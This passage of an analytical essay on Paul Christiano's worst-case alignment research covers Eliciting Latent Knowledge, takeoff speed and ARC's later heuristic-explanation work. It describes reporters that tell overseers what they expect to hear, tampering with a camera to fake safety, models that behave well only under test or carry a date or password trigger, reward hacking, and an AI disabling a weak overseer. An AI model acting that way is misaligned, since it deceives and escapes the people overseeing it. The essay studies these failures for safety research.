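AI assistants could teach people more physics first, so that the operator could set subtler traps. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, but object that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more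 computing power to train, and a method that multiplied the computing power AI needs would fail their requirement that it be competitive.

The next repair accepts the tie and adds a penalty for complexity. Training now minimises

errors + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Since both reporters make no errors, the simpler one wins. That ought to be the direct translator, because it needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, whereas the human simulator needs an entire model of how people think about the world.

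The complexity penalty may stop favouring the direct translator as the predictor grows, because the translator may get more complex while the human simulator stays the same size. To use invented numbers, suppose the human simulator always has a complexity of 1,000. A direct translator for a modest predictor might have a complexity of only 200, so the penalty would select it. A much larger predictor that describes the world in terms of physical fields might need a translator with a complexity of 3,000, and the same penalty would select the human simulator. So the method could work in every test on weaker systems and then fail on a stronger one.

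The third repair relies on the predictor generating the final video last. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that a robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator needs the predicted video to determine what people will see. Penalising each reporter for the amount of computation it relies on should therefore favour the direct translator.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* answers with the example of a very careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, whether or not he goes on to steal it. A dishonest reporter could stop as soon as it established either that the diamond was safe or that people would believe it was. It would sometimes finish earlier than the direct translator,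 so if this shortcut ever saved computation during training, the penalty could favour the dishonest reporter.

These counterexamples don't show that the problem is insoluble, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't claim that they do. It leaves open the possibility that a clever dataset would give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed. After trying several repairs, Christiano and his coauthors say they are no longer sure there is any fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

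### What ELK assumes about models

In the main test case, both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which of them depend directly on which others. Each variable has a probability given its parents, the variables whose arrows lead to it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a complete state of the world:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

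The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the proposed actions, then works out the probabilities of the other variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter could then translate easily by searching the points for the diamond and checking which human description fits.

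The authors don't expect a trained neural network to be this tidy. They defend the assumption by arguing that a worst-case method has to work for any possible predictor, including a Bayes net. They also think that real models probably do some reasoning of this kind, among much else, and that the added complexity is unlikely to make honesty easier to achieve. It might only delay the point at which a method fails. In their caricatured example, a method that failed for pure Bayes nets with a billion parameters might work for real models until they reached a trillion.

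The defence justifies ruling out algorithms that are claimed to work in every case. It is much weaker evidence about whether the human simulator will appear in practice, which depends on what training tends to produce. The authors concede that a real model's concepts may turn out to be much like ours, and consider the optimistic stories plausible. They also don't know how much of ELK the test case captures. It leaves out predictors that themselves learn or pursue goals, and they can't say whether matching human concepts to the predictor's accounts for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

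They also assume that there is a right translation to find, though they admit that they cannot specify exactly what it should do in general, or even why one should expect it to exist. To limit this problem, they consider only concrete questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond has left the room. Replying to *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Charlie Steiner argued that even "the same diamond" depends on how people happen to divide up the world, and that an AI searching hard for plans might find the cases where those details matter. His worry seems reasonable for a finished system, but it matters less for the existing counterexamples, where the diamond is plainly gone.

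### Whether ELK assumes anything about speed

None of the counterexamples depends on how quickly AI improves. With a predictor of a given size, the two reporters tie whether developers took ten years or a week to build it. The dictionary gets longer because the predictor is larger, and the careful robber needs only a predictor that can foresee what people will believe. A longer takeoff would give people more time to learn science, but it would not answer the objection to teaching them more of it, because that objection concerns the total amount of computation.

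Takeoff speed matters more to the case for working on the problem now. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* warns that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, and that this would be much worse if progress were very rapid. It also says that a worst-case solution would make survival significantly more likely if progress is fast or humanity's response is uncoordinated, and calls this ARC's "plan A". Both statements are conditional, so someone who gave fast progress only a modest probability could make them.

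A slow takeoff could even make some of the theory unnecessary. In a footnote to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano and his co-authors say that with more time they would have liked to test methods by training a reporter on labels from weaker overseers and checking its answers against better-informed ones. Developers could repeat such a test on each new generation of models, and a takeoff lasting years might include several generations. If the reporters kept answering honestly when they could have fooled the weaker overseers, that would be some evidence that ELK was easy in practice. It would not be conclusive, because a method like the complexity penalty might pass every such test until the predictor became too large.

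None of this establishes what the co-authors expect. Xu wrote in the replies to the announcement that the world might get weirder much faster than people could come to understand it, but he was explaining why they wanted an AI to keep giving straight answers to simple questions, not forecasting how long takeoff will last. Cotra's well-known framework for estimating timelines doesn't show her view of takeoff either. Signing a report that raises concerns about rapid progress doesn't commit either of them to expecting it, so the question of a mismatch arises here only for Christiano.

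### The gap between his research and his hopes

Christiano studies cases where almost everything goes wrong, but much of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* describes easier worlds that also give him hope. He expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures. He thinks they can study in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour, and that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. But he says most of these points are not part of his central alignment hopes or plans. His reasons for disagreeing with Yudkowsky's pessimism are therefore largely separate from his research.

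He had been blunter about this in the comments on *My research methodology*. A critic complained that Christiano's calm tone would lead readers to underestimate how hard he thought alignment was, because he was counting, without saying so, on technology that did not exist. Christiano replied that most of his optimism did not come from such technology. He was far more hopeful about the technology than the critic was, and guessed that it might remove 25 to 50 percent of the total alignment risk. But more of their disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" was much more likely than the critic thought to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

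The ELK report attributes two positions to people who are generally optimistic about alignment, and one of them is close to improvising until AI can help. People who hold it hope to get by with weaker systems whose work humans can check, and to use those systems to reach a safer situation before ELK becomes a serious problem. Christiano apparently thinks this has a good chance of success, but he works on what would be needed if it failed.

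There is a second gap, between ELK and his account of how things might go wrong. In the 2021 question-and-answer session, someone asked him to suppose that AI had caused human extinction and explain why. His best guess was that developers weren't even following best practices, and critics could give pretty good arguments that something was wrong. People had fixed the most obvious problems, and the remaining ones were still fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently. The SmartVault scenario is almost the reverse, since everything looks perfect and nobody has grounds for complaint. A solution to ELK would help in the scenario he described only if it made the critics' warnings more convincing or was easy enough to use that careless developers adopted it anyway.

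This is some evidence against his agenda, but less than it might seem, because a programme need not address the most likely catastrophe if it reduces the total risk enough. If the risk would otherwise be 20 percent, removing 25 to 50 percent of it would lower it to between 10 and 15 percent, a remarkable achievement for a few people. The figures are Christiano's guess about his own field, so they show that his position is coherent but give others little reason to share it.

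He also never claimed that theory should replace experiments. In *My research methodology* he puts the chance at about 50 percent that no big theoretical insights are coming and empirical work is all that matters, and he concludes that the field can't wait for theory. He expects that even if he found a really good algorithm, people would eventually put orders of magnitude more effort into applied work than into the theory behind it. People who expect a slow takeoff are supposed to value experiments, and these views fit that, but his choice to spend his own time on theory doesn't.

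Christiano's view of takeoff and his agenda seem compatible so far. Work on ELK needs time before AI becomes dangerous, which his timelines probably allow, and it doesn't need feedback from dangerous systems. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't undermine the theoretical work, though it does strengthen the case for spending his time on experiments instead. Takeoff speed still matters to his agenda, because by his own account a worst-case solution is worth more if progress is fast. The larger gap in his published statements is between the difficulty he works on and the difficulty he expects. Whether this is a real conflict depends on his reasons for planning for the worst case.

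## Why someone who expects a slow takeoff might still plan for the worst case

Christiano gives five main reasons for working on the worst case. Some would be equally good at any takeoff speed, so they remove the conflict with his takeoff view, but they don't explain why a gradualist in particular would choose theory. Others start from his beliefs about takeoff and, if they hold up, reconcile those beliefs with his agenda.

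### Failure stories are quicker than experiments

Christiano argues in *My research methodology* that it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice. An experiment on a large model takes code, data and computing time, and the result may hold only for that model. Thinking of a failure story might take an afternoon and rule out a whole family of algorithms. Because an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in extreme toy cases too, he can also study those, which are easier to reason about. Christiano and colleagues suggest that designing an algorithm for the worst case might therefore be easier than designing one that works in practice.

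Christiano's method is quick mainly at rejecting algorithms, because one plausible story of failure is enough to rule an algorithm out. Accepting one is much harder. A commenter on the essay objected that Christiano would have to rule out every plausible failure story, which seems to require the understanding of the algorithm's behaviour that he hoped to do without, and worried that solutions to toy cases would fail on real ones. Christiano replied that the quick phase lasts until failure stories become hard to find, and that the field was a long way from that point. After that, researchers would try to explain why no failure story could exist, and applied work would become a higher priority.

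Deciding what counts as a plausible story is a more awkward problem. Rohin Shah offered one that seems to count against every training algorithm. The designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked one arises. Designers always overlook something, so this story is always available. Christiano said that he starts from stories about as vague as this and makes them more specific. He asks what the model learned, why training would find that rather than something that scores better, and why it leads the model to kill people. Many stories turn out to be implausible once he adds this detail. He agreed that deciding when to stop adding detail takes discretion, and Shah said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about it, which is a drawback for an organisation that wants to hire people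 to use the method.

ARC also acknowledges, in its summary of its theoretical research, that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Suppose that networks trained on human writing always end up with roughly human concepts. A technique that relied on this might work on every model ever built, yet a worst-case researcher would reject it within minutes. The method is fast partly because researchers discard ideas like this.

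This argument has little to do with takeoff speed, because researchers can invent failure stories just as quickly whether takeoff will last four years or a month. It is more than an appeal to comparative advantage, since it also depends on how fast each kind of research moves, but it doesn't reconcile the agenda with a slow takeoff. If anything, a slow takeoff weakens the argument slightly, because experimenters then have more time to wait for their results.

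### A method that works at any speed

Christiano also says outright that algorithms designed for the worst case have a good chance of working even if nobody knows what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance. The logic is simple. Let L(a, w) be the harm that training algorithm a does in world w, and let P(w) be the probability of that world. Then

Σ P(w) × L(a, w) ≤ max L(a, w),

where the sum and the maximum both run over all the worlds under consideration. The average harm can't exceed the harm in the worst world, so an algorithm that is acceptable there is acceptable on average, whatever probability one gives to a fast takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both use it without settling their argument. The reverse does not hold. An algorithm that does no harm in 99 equally likely worlds and 100 units in the last has an average of only 1, which is little comfort to anyone in the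 last world.

One objection is that such an algorithm may not exist. A researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions told Shlegeris that most of these assumptions make a problem impossible. The researcher was more hopeful that findings from present-day models would carry over all the way to AGI. Machine learning offers some support for this pessimism, since no learning algorithm can predict well in every possible world. But more modest guarantees are possible, since some algorithms provably do almost as well, over time, as the best of a fixed set of strategies, even if an opponent chooses the data.

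Christiano hopes that avoiding egregious misalignment is a similarly modest goal. He compares egregious misalignment to a compressed file that, when opened, makes the computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. He thinks careful programmers should be able to prevent that, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He doesn't have this intuition about engineering in general. If asked whether someone should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he would instinctively ask why that should be possible. Another commenter found egregious misalignment entirely natural and expected, perhaps because an AI with almost any goal has reasons to seek power. Neither intuition settles the matter, and by Christiano's own estimate there is a good chance that he is wrong.

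If Christiano is right, takeoff speed makes no difference to whether the algorithm works. It still affects whether anyone should spend years looking for one, because in a slow takeoff experimenters might find something good enough first. An algorithm that doesn't depend on takeoff speed is therefore most useful to someone who is unsure what the speed will be. Christiano was unsure, and put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 25 percent.

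### Which kind of worst case ELK assumes

People assume the worst for different reasons, and Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse them, as he had recently caught himself doing. Apart from the logistic argument about where effort does the most good, he gives four main reasons, and they call for different answers to someone who says a scenario is far-fetched.

One reason to plan for the worst case is that an adversary may be searching for it. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Even if very few possible actions are disastrous, that doesn't help when the AI is looking for exactly those. ELK relies on this reasoning when it discusses how the vault's AI searches for plans. Perhaps only one plan in a billion fakes the camera picture, but a powerful search for plans that look good may well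 find it.

Training can also go wrong without an adversary, because most of the models it might produce are bad. The risk then depends on how common the bad models are. Shlegeris says that if half the models training might find were aligned, humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, isn't an adversary. ELK's reporter is produced by this kind of process, so a critic who thinks training is unlikely to produce the human simulator may be right.

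Christiano and colleagues can still answer that they want a method that works either way. A cryptographer assumes that someone is reading every message for the same reason. A code designed for a private line may fail if someone is listening, so she looks for one that works in both cases. If she can't find one, she learns that she will have to keep eavesdroppers off the line some other way. This reasoning is the main justification for ELK's worst-case assumptions.

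The remaining reason to plan for the worst case is that a hundred individually unlikely problems may add up to a serious one. This reason has little to do with ELK, because ELK does not try to block each kind of tampering separately.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography didn't make him much more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano answered that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe the possible attacks, and the main problem is that other people don't care enough about security to act. He guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in the theoretical model behind a security proof for SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. His answer supports his method, which depends on suspicious people being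 able to think of failures in advance, but it also raises the concern that AI developers might ignore the theorists too.

His other answer was that alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place. The eavesdropper exists whatever the cryptographer does, but a training method that worked would never produce an AI that wanted to exploit the method's weaknesses. The distinction seems fair, although it doesn't help a developer who has already trained a deceptive model.

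### Years may still be too short

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives the reason most closely tied to Christiano's view of takeoff. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and they often settle disagreements about method only when failure forces them to. But developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. AI might also go, within a few years, from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it. Christiano concludes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the highest-level questions.

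*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* uses aviation to show how long trial and error can take. About one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of roughly 100. At that rate, deaths would fall by about 31 percent over a four-year takeoff. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who can retrain a model much faster than an aircraft maker can replace a fleet. But an AI system's failure may be harder to recognise than a plane crash.

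A commenter on Christiano's list doubted that companies could put off alignment for so long, since many commercial uses may depend on solving parts of it. The commenter's example was that no one could let an AI run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things. That is surely true if the AI causes blackouts, which the operator would notice and pay to prevent. But the operator would have no commercial reason to reject a model that ran the grid perfectly and would seize control of it if it ever got a safe opportunity. Customers can force companies to fix only the faults that customers can see, which is the same limitation as in Christiano's story of the employee and the performance review.

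Christiano's own optimism about learning from experiments is a more serious difficulty. He points out that researchers already have toy models of misalignment and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. He thinks the lack of outside pressure makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. If he is right, anyone already worried about alignment can run useful experiments without waiting for a disaster. The argument gives good reason to distrust ordinary commercial trial and error, but it doesn't yet show why a worried researcher should prefer theory to careful experiments.

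### The exchange with Gabriel Alfour

In a written conversation in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano gave rough figures for how much time and feedback he expected. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought that AI companies were racing, that alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that there was little time to get better at it.

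Christiano thought concern about AI would delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case where things were going badly. Alfour agreed. Christiano thought longer delays would run into institutional, political and social obstacles. Adding these delays to his 2021 estimate of one to five years for takeoff gives a total of 15 months to seven years. Even seven years is short for a field that has to invent its methods, test them and get every leading developer to use them.

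Christiano and Alfour disagreed more about how much effort would go into alignment. Christiano expected it to receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. Alfour also doubted that funders could tell useful alignment research from useless research. If they can't, a larger budget might not help much.

Christiano was far more hopeful about feedback than his choice of research would suggest. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by means its makers did not intend, in the laboratory before it became catastrophic. They could also measure whether they were reducing it, which should tell them something about the risk of an AI coup. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. If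 it turned out to be a problem at all, he gave better than even odds that researchers could study it in advance too. He also thought most plausible approaches could be tried on weaker systems. For instance, if a safety method required people to understand a model's internals, they could check whether they understood those of a model that was not yet dangerous.

Alfour's main reply was that AI systems might change abruptly. A model with access to the internet could start storing information there, and tools that examined only its internal weights would miss that information. Christiano answered that researchers could study such changes if they happened often, and asked why a change that happened only once would come at about the same time as catastrophe. Alfour said the two need not coincide, as long as the change came too late for anyone to study it properly. He didn't give a convincing mechanism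 for this timing, so I don't think his reply refutes Christiano's argument. But to the extent that Christiano is right about researchers getting feedback, his case for doing theory instead of experiments is weaker.

Christiano also described an experiment in which an AI works under a deliberately weak overseer who corrects it whenever it cheats. The AI behaves well until it is clever enough to incapacitate the overseer, and then does so on its first attempt. He thought this result, together with evidence that a real AI might be capable of a coup, would be enough to make the leading companies slow down. Alfour expected the companies to say that a laboratory result didn't count against the system they had already deployed.

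But Christiano thought that experiments with artificially weak overseers could mislead. If real people rate a model's behaviour during training, the model might start to fail only once it surpasses them, and these experiments would not show that. Language models make the problem worse because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, which is in effect supervision at a human level. ELK is meant to close the gap between what a planning AI understands and what the AI helping to supervise it reports, and Christiano told Alfour that his own work concentrated on this gap.

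After this exchange, a narrower argument still holds. Experiments will probably reveal a lot, but perhaps not much about failures that first appear above human level. Even if takeoff lasts a few years, there may be no time left to invent a remedy once anyone can observe those failures directly. This argument reconciles worst-case theory with a slow takeoff, but it justifies only theoretical work on failures that weaker systems don't show.

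### Having a plan ready

Christiano wants a plan on paper in case the problem emerges quickly, since the field currently improves its methods as problems appear. ARC makes a similar but milder argument. It expects modern methods to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. It thinks practitioners may adapt before the consequences are catastrophic, but that adopting scalable methods further in advance would reduce the risk. Someone who expects practitioners to adapt in time can still accept this argument, since the work is insurance in case they don't.

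Suppose that developing a reliable training method takes four years, two for design on paper and two for laboratory work. If the problem becomes undeniable two years before it is too late to fix, developers who already have a paper design could finish just in time, while those starting from nothing would be only halfway through. With five years' warning, both groups would finish in time, and the early design would only have saved effort.

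One objection comes from Christiano himself, who tells Yudkowsky that he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for, and that Yudkowsky has no clear picture of what successful plans look like in the real world. If success usually involves a lot of improvisation, years spent on a plan may be wasted. But Christiano wants a good starting point, and he expects developers to keep adapting and learning even if they have one. A worst-case method should also be less likely than most to become obsolete, because its designers have not assumed a particular kind of AI.

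The plan is good insurance only if someone does some of the experiments before an emergency. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that even a convincing argument on paper may leave important quantities for experimenters to measure, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as an ordinary one or 101 times as much. A method at the higher figure would be almost useless in an emergency, and nobody would know which figure was right without testing.

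Christiano expects a slow takeoff but sees a real chance that the transition takes months, so his agenda can plan for the worst case without contradicting his view. Without those probabilities, "It is good to be prepared" could justify almost anything. The argument gets stronger as the chance of a sudden transition rises.

### What a failed search could teach

Worst-case research might be useful even if it never produces a method. Christiano and colleagues would accept either a solution to ELK that appears to work on paper or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that a solution should exist. Christiano finds that people in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to see clearly why they can't. Even P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem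 whose solutions they can quickly check, has yielded what he calls consolation prizes, namely results about why it is so hard to settle.

For alignment, the goal would be to find a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. A commenter on his essay proposed a candidate that applies to schemes in which helper models supervise a more powerful one. The helper has to be capable enough to be useful, yet simple enough for people to be sure it is safe without further help. If no model is both, developers will eventually train a dangerous helper with nothing to check it. The commenter compared this with evolution, in which the first mammal was presumably simple enough and humans may be useful enough, but no creature in between was both. The comparison is weak because, as the commenter acknowledged, evolution wasn't selecting for such a creature. Still, the proposal gives experimenters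 something definite to look for. A firm result of this kind might also be an argument against building AI that way at all.

Christiano says MIRI's failure to find a "coherent formula for corrigibility" (a corrigible AI lets people correct it) is not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has spent very little effort on the problem. By the same reasoning, if a few people at ARC looked for a worst-case method for several years and gave up, that would be weak evidence that no such method exists. He can answer that he is hoping for an explanation of the failure, and that a good counterexample is informative however few people looked for it. But the researchers could easily run out of ideas without finding one.

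An impossibility result would hold at any takeoff speed, so this reason mostly doesn't depend on speed. But it is the only one of Christiano's reasons that gets stronger as takeoff gets slower, because the result would be more useful if experimenters had years of increasingly capable models in which to look for the hard case.

### Christiano's odds and the case for doing both

In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method that looks sound, which he thought was high enough to be worth the gamble. He attributed his optimism largely to a "soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier he would have given a much lower figure, but he had since come to see how AI assistants might improve human judgement and how his theoretical ideas might work in practice. He was also encouraged that modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms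 that look good on paper and keep working at scale, since an alignment method might do the same. He saw the vagueness of the problem as a reason for doubt, and he named feasibility as one of his biggest worries about his approach.

These odds are hard to reconcile with the 50 percent chance he gave that no big theoretical insight is coming. If a method that looks sound requires a big insight, it can be found in at most half of cases, so a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding one means succeeding in at least half of the cases where success is possible. That is a lot to expect of a small group of theorists. However, he put a question mark after the 50 percent and probably did not intend anyone to divide one figure by the other.

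Christiano's most obvious reason for wanting applied work to go on alongside theory is the even chance that theory leads nowhere. If takeoff were eight years away and theorists needed five to find out whether their approach worked, a field that waited for them would have three years left for experiments, whatever the answer. He also argues that somebody will eventually have to make alignment techniques work in real systems, so the field needs practice and teams with a good record of applied work. He adds that experiments might turn up something nobody had thought of, or show that alignment is easier than it looks, and it would be better to know that early.

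These are reasons for the field to do both kinds of work, but they don't settle which kind Christiano should do. He remarks in the same essay that very few of the many people working on alignment take his approach. That gives him some reason to do theory, since one more theorist may add more where there are almost none, though he doesn't say how many there should be. ARC said it expected to stay with theory until it became more pessimistic about whether the problems were tractable, or grew large enough to branch out.

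## What became of the worst-case programme between 2022 and 2026

ARC kept working on theory after 2022 but gave up most of the approaches it had tried for ELK. It turned to the more general problem of understanding a neural network well enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations. Christiano worked for the US government for part of this period and returned to run ARC in 2026, by which time he thought people might lose control of AI very soon. The last step of the test is to ask whether this history fits his original reasons for doing theory.

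### Explanations instead of proofs

The SmartVault's predictor might show a diamond on screen because the diamond is there, or because somebody has tampered with the camera. If researchers had a precise account of how the network normally arrives at its prediction, they could check whether that account still held for a new plan, and reject the plan if the diamond appeared on screen for some other reason. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and for some years considered it the most promising way to tell the two cases apart.

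The account would be a heuristic explanation, which formally explains why a network behaves as it does but supports a best guess rather than a proof. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example from arithmetic in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

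Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling treats them as representative and puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A heuristic estimate presumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to score either way, so they add nothing to the expected total and the estimated average is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is far better if the presumption is right, which nobody has proved. ARC is betting that if the presumption were wrong, there would be a reason that someone could state and the estimator could then take into account.

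This is relevant to alignment because it does not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may do so because it can detect that they are tests.

### Events too rare to find by sampling

ARC then began to apply heuristic explanations to a narrower task, low probability estimation, which is estimating how often a model will do something too rare for testers to see. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032 (Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*). Random tests today would almost never trigger the bad behaviour, but almost any input might trigger it once 2032 arrived.

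Eric Neyman, also of ARC, works through a simple case in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. A catastrophe detector, itself an AI system, inspects each of a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million. If they are independent, the chance of an alarm is

10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18).

Testers would need to sample about 10^18 outputs to find one such output, which would take nearly 32,000 years at a million outputs a second. Someone who knew how the detector and the model worked could estimate the three probabilities separately using about three million samples, which would take three seconds at the same rate.

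The calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If a mention of 2032 made all three hold together, the alarm could sound for one output in a million, a trillion times as often as the estimate implies. So the estimator needs information about how the network produces its outputs, which a heuristic explanation is supposed to provide.

Hilton's team tried several methods on small language models with one to four layers. The method based on heuristic explanations did better than naive sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs that cause the rare behaviour. ARC points out that such searches can fail in theory, for example if a model responds only to a password too long for anyone to guess. This is a fair reason to continue, but it means the case for the theory still rested on hypothetical models, while a method that needed fewer resources worked better on the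 models tested.

### Competing with sampling

A visitor who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) found that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on existing systems. The aim that ARC adopted in 2025 is much easier to test. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is

variance / N.

With a variance of 0.25 and 10,000 inputs, for instance, the typical error is the square root of 0.25/10,000, or 0.005. ARC's matching sampling principle is the claim that, for any network design, some other method can do at least as well as sampling with about the same amount of computation. That method is not allowed to assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. It is given an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, the numbers that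 training adjusts.

The original purpose was to find events that sampling misses. The aim here is only to match sampling, because some networks are little more than noise, and no method can do much better than sampling on those. Neyman expects that a method that matched sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones, because they contain structure it could exploit.

The explanations would be long formal objects for a program to use, and people would not necessarily be able to read them. This sets ARC apart from most interpretability research. Christiano gave the example of a chess-playing AI that sometimes chose to play badly. The estimator would only output a lower chance of winning in those games, because whatever makes the AI try is part of why it wins. It would never output that the AI wasn't trying.

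ARC still plans for the worst case in how it hopes to find the explanations. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the network being trained and record each piece of structure as it appears. Neyman says that if this took as much computation as the training itself, the total would double, and he considers that a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

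### What ARC can and cannot do so far

The successes so far are mostly with random objects. By the end of 2025, ARC had a method that was competitive with sampling at estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the right side of every plane in a set of random planes. It had extended this to a few other problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. For networks with random weights, it also had a method that works layer by layer from the inputs to the output, estimating each layer's averages, variances and higher-order correlations from those of the layer before.

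AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, reports that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods outperform sampling on very wide random networks but break down as the networks get deeper. In 2026 the two organisations offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods (ARC, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The blog post *predicting a network without running* gives the size of the contest's network as 32 layers of 256 neurons, or about 2.1 million weights. The weights are random, and the network has not been trained.

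ARC's real goal is to explain trained networks, and it has much less to report on those. Neyman says it has made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which the first layer is extremely wide and only the second is trained. Christiano said in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of tiny ones, would be a huge milestone. One network in AlgZoo has 432 weights, while the largest language models have trillions. A reader told Christiano that they had already worked out the small network's accuracy, about 95.3 percent, directly from its weights, but the code was private.

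Winer also writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and pass it to an estimator. ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down. No one has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise conjecture either. Winer says he can't begin to articulate how it would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside. Yet ARC was supposed to return to ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection, so the vault problem is about as open as it was nearly five years ago. Christiano had thought major progress within a year was unlikely, but he had also hoped that AI companies could adopt ARC's first results immediately, and they could not use any of this work.

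### Criticism from a former researcher

The most detailed critic of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is David Matolcsi, who worked on its theory as a researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and had become very sceptical of the agenda by the time he left. ARC directs readers to his posts.

One of his main objections concerns facts that have no explanation. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because people do, and there is no further explanation. But if an explanation can include that fact as an assumption, it might also include the assumption that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and a deceptive model would then pass. In 2025, ARC had no clear rule for which facts needed explaining, and thought it might have to leave some facts about chess unexplained, such as how many pawns a queen is worth.

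Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, including chess, and to assume only facts about data from outside it, preferring the simplest ones. A few weights can store the fact about Obama, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would include it among the basic facts. This seems a good answer in principle, but ARC can't test it until it can explain a trained network at all.

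Matolcsi also doubted that ARC could decide how much effort to spend explaining each part of a network. A tendency to scheme might contribute nothing to a model's ordinary performance, so a search for explanations of that performance could miss it. ARC had thought that explaining every aspect of a model would probably be too hard, but it has now taken on that task. Christiano says ARC doesn't need to divide its effort this way, because one explanation about as large as the network should cover all the structure it has learned. He admits that this makes the agenda look more ambitious, but says it also makes it clearer and quicker to refute.

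They agree about a third problem, which is that explaining one AI won't show that another AI it builds is safe. Christiano replied that ARC would help AIs doing research as it helps human researchers, by giving them good techniques, and that it offers no guarantee about every future system. Matolcsi still sees a decent chance that the work will produce some useful practical technique even if the larger plan fails.

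A reader of Christiano's 2026 announcement objected, more philosophically, that a complete account of a model's computation wouldn't settle whether the model is aligned, because that depends on what people want and on what happens in the world. Christiano proposes asking the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That would be very useful, but it fails if the AI can arrange for the investigation to find nothing, as with the faked camera. He has some ideas about how to refer to the diamond itself and not just to evidence of it, but says they are far from complete. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

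### Christiano's work outside theory

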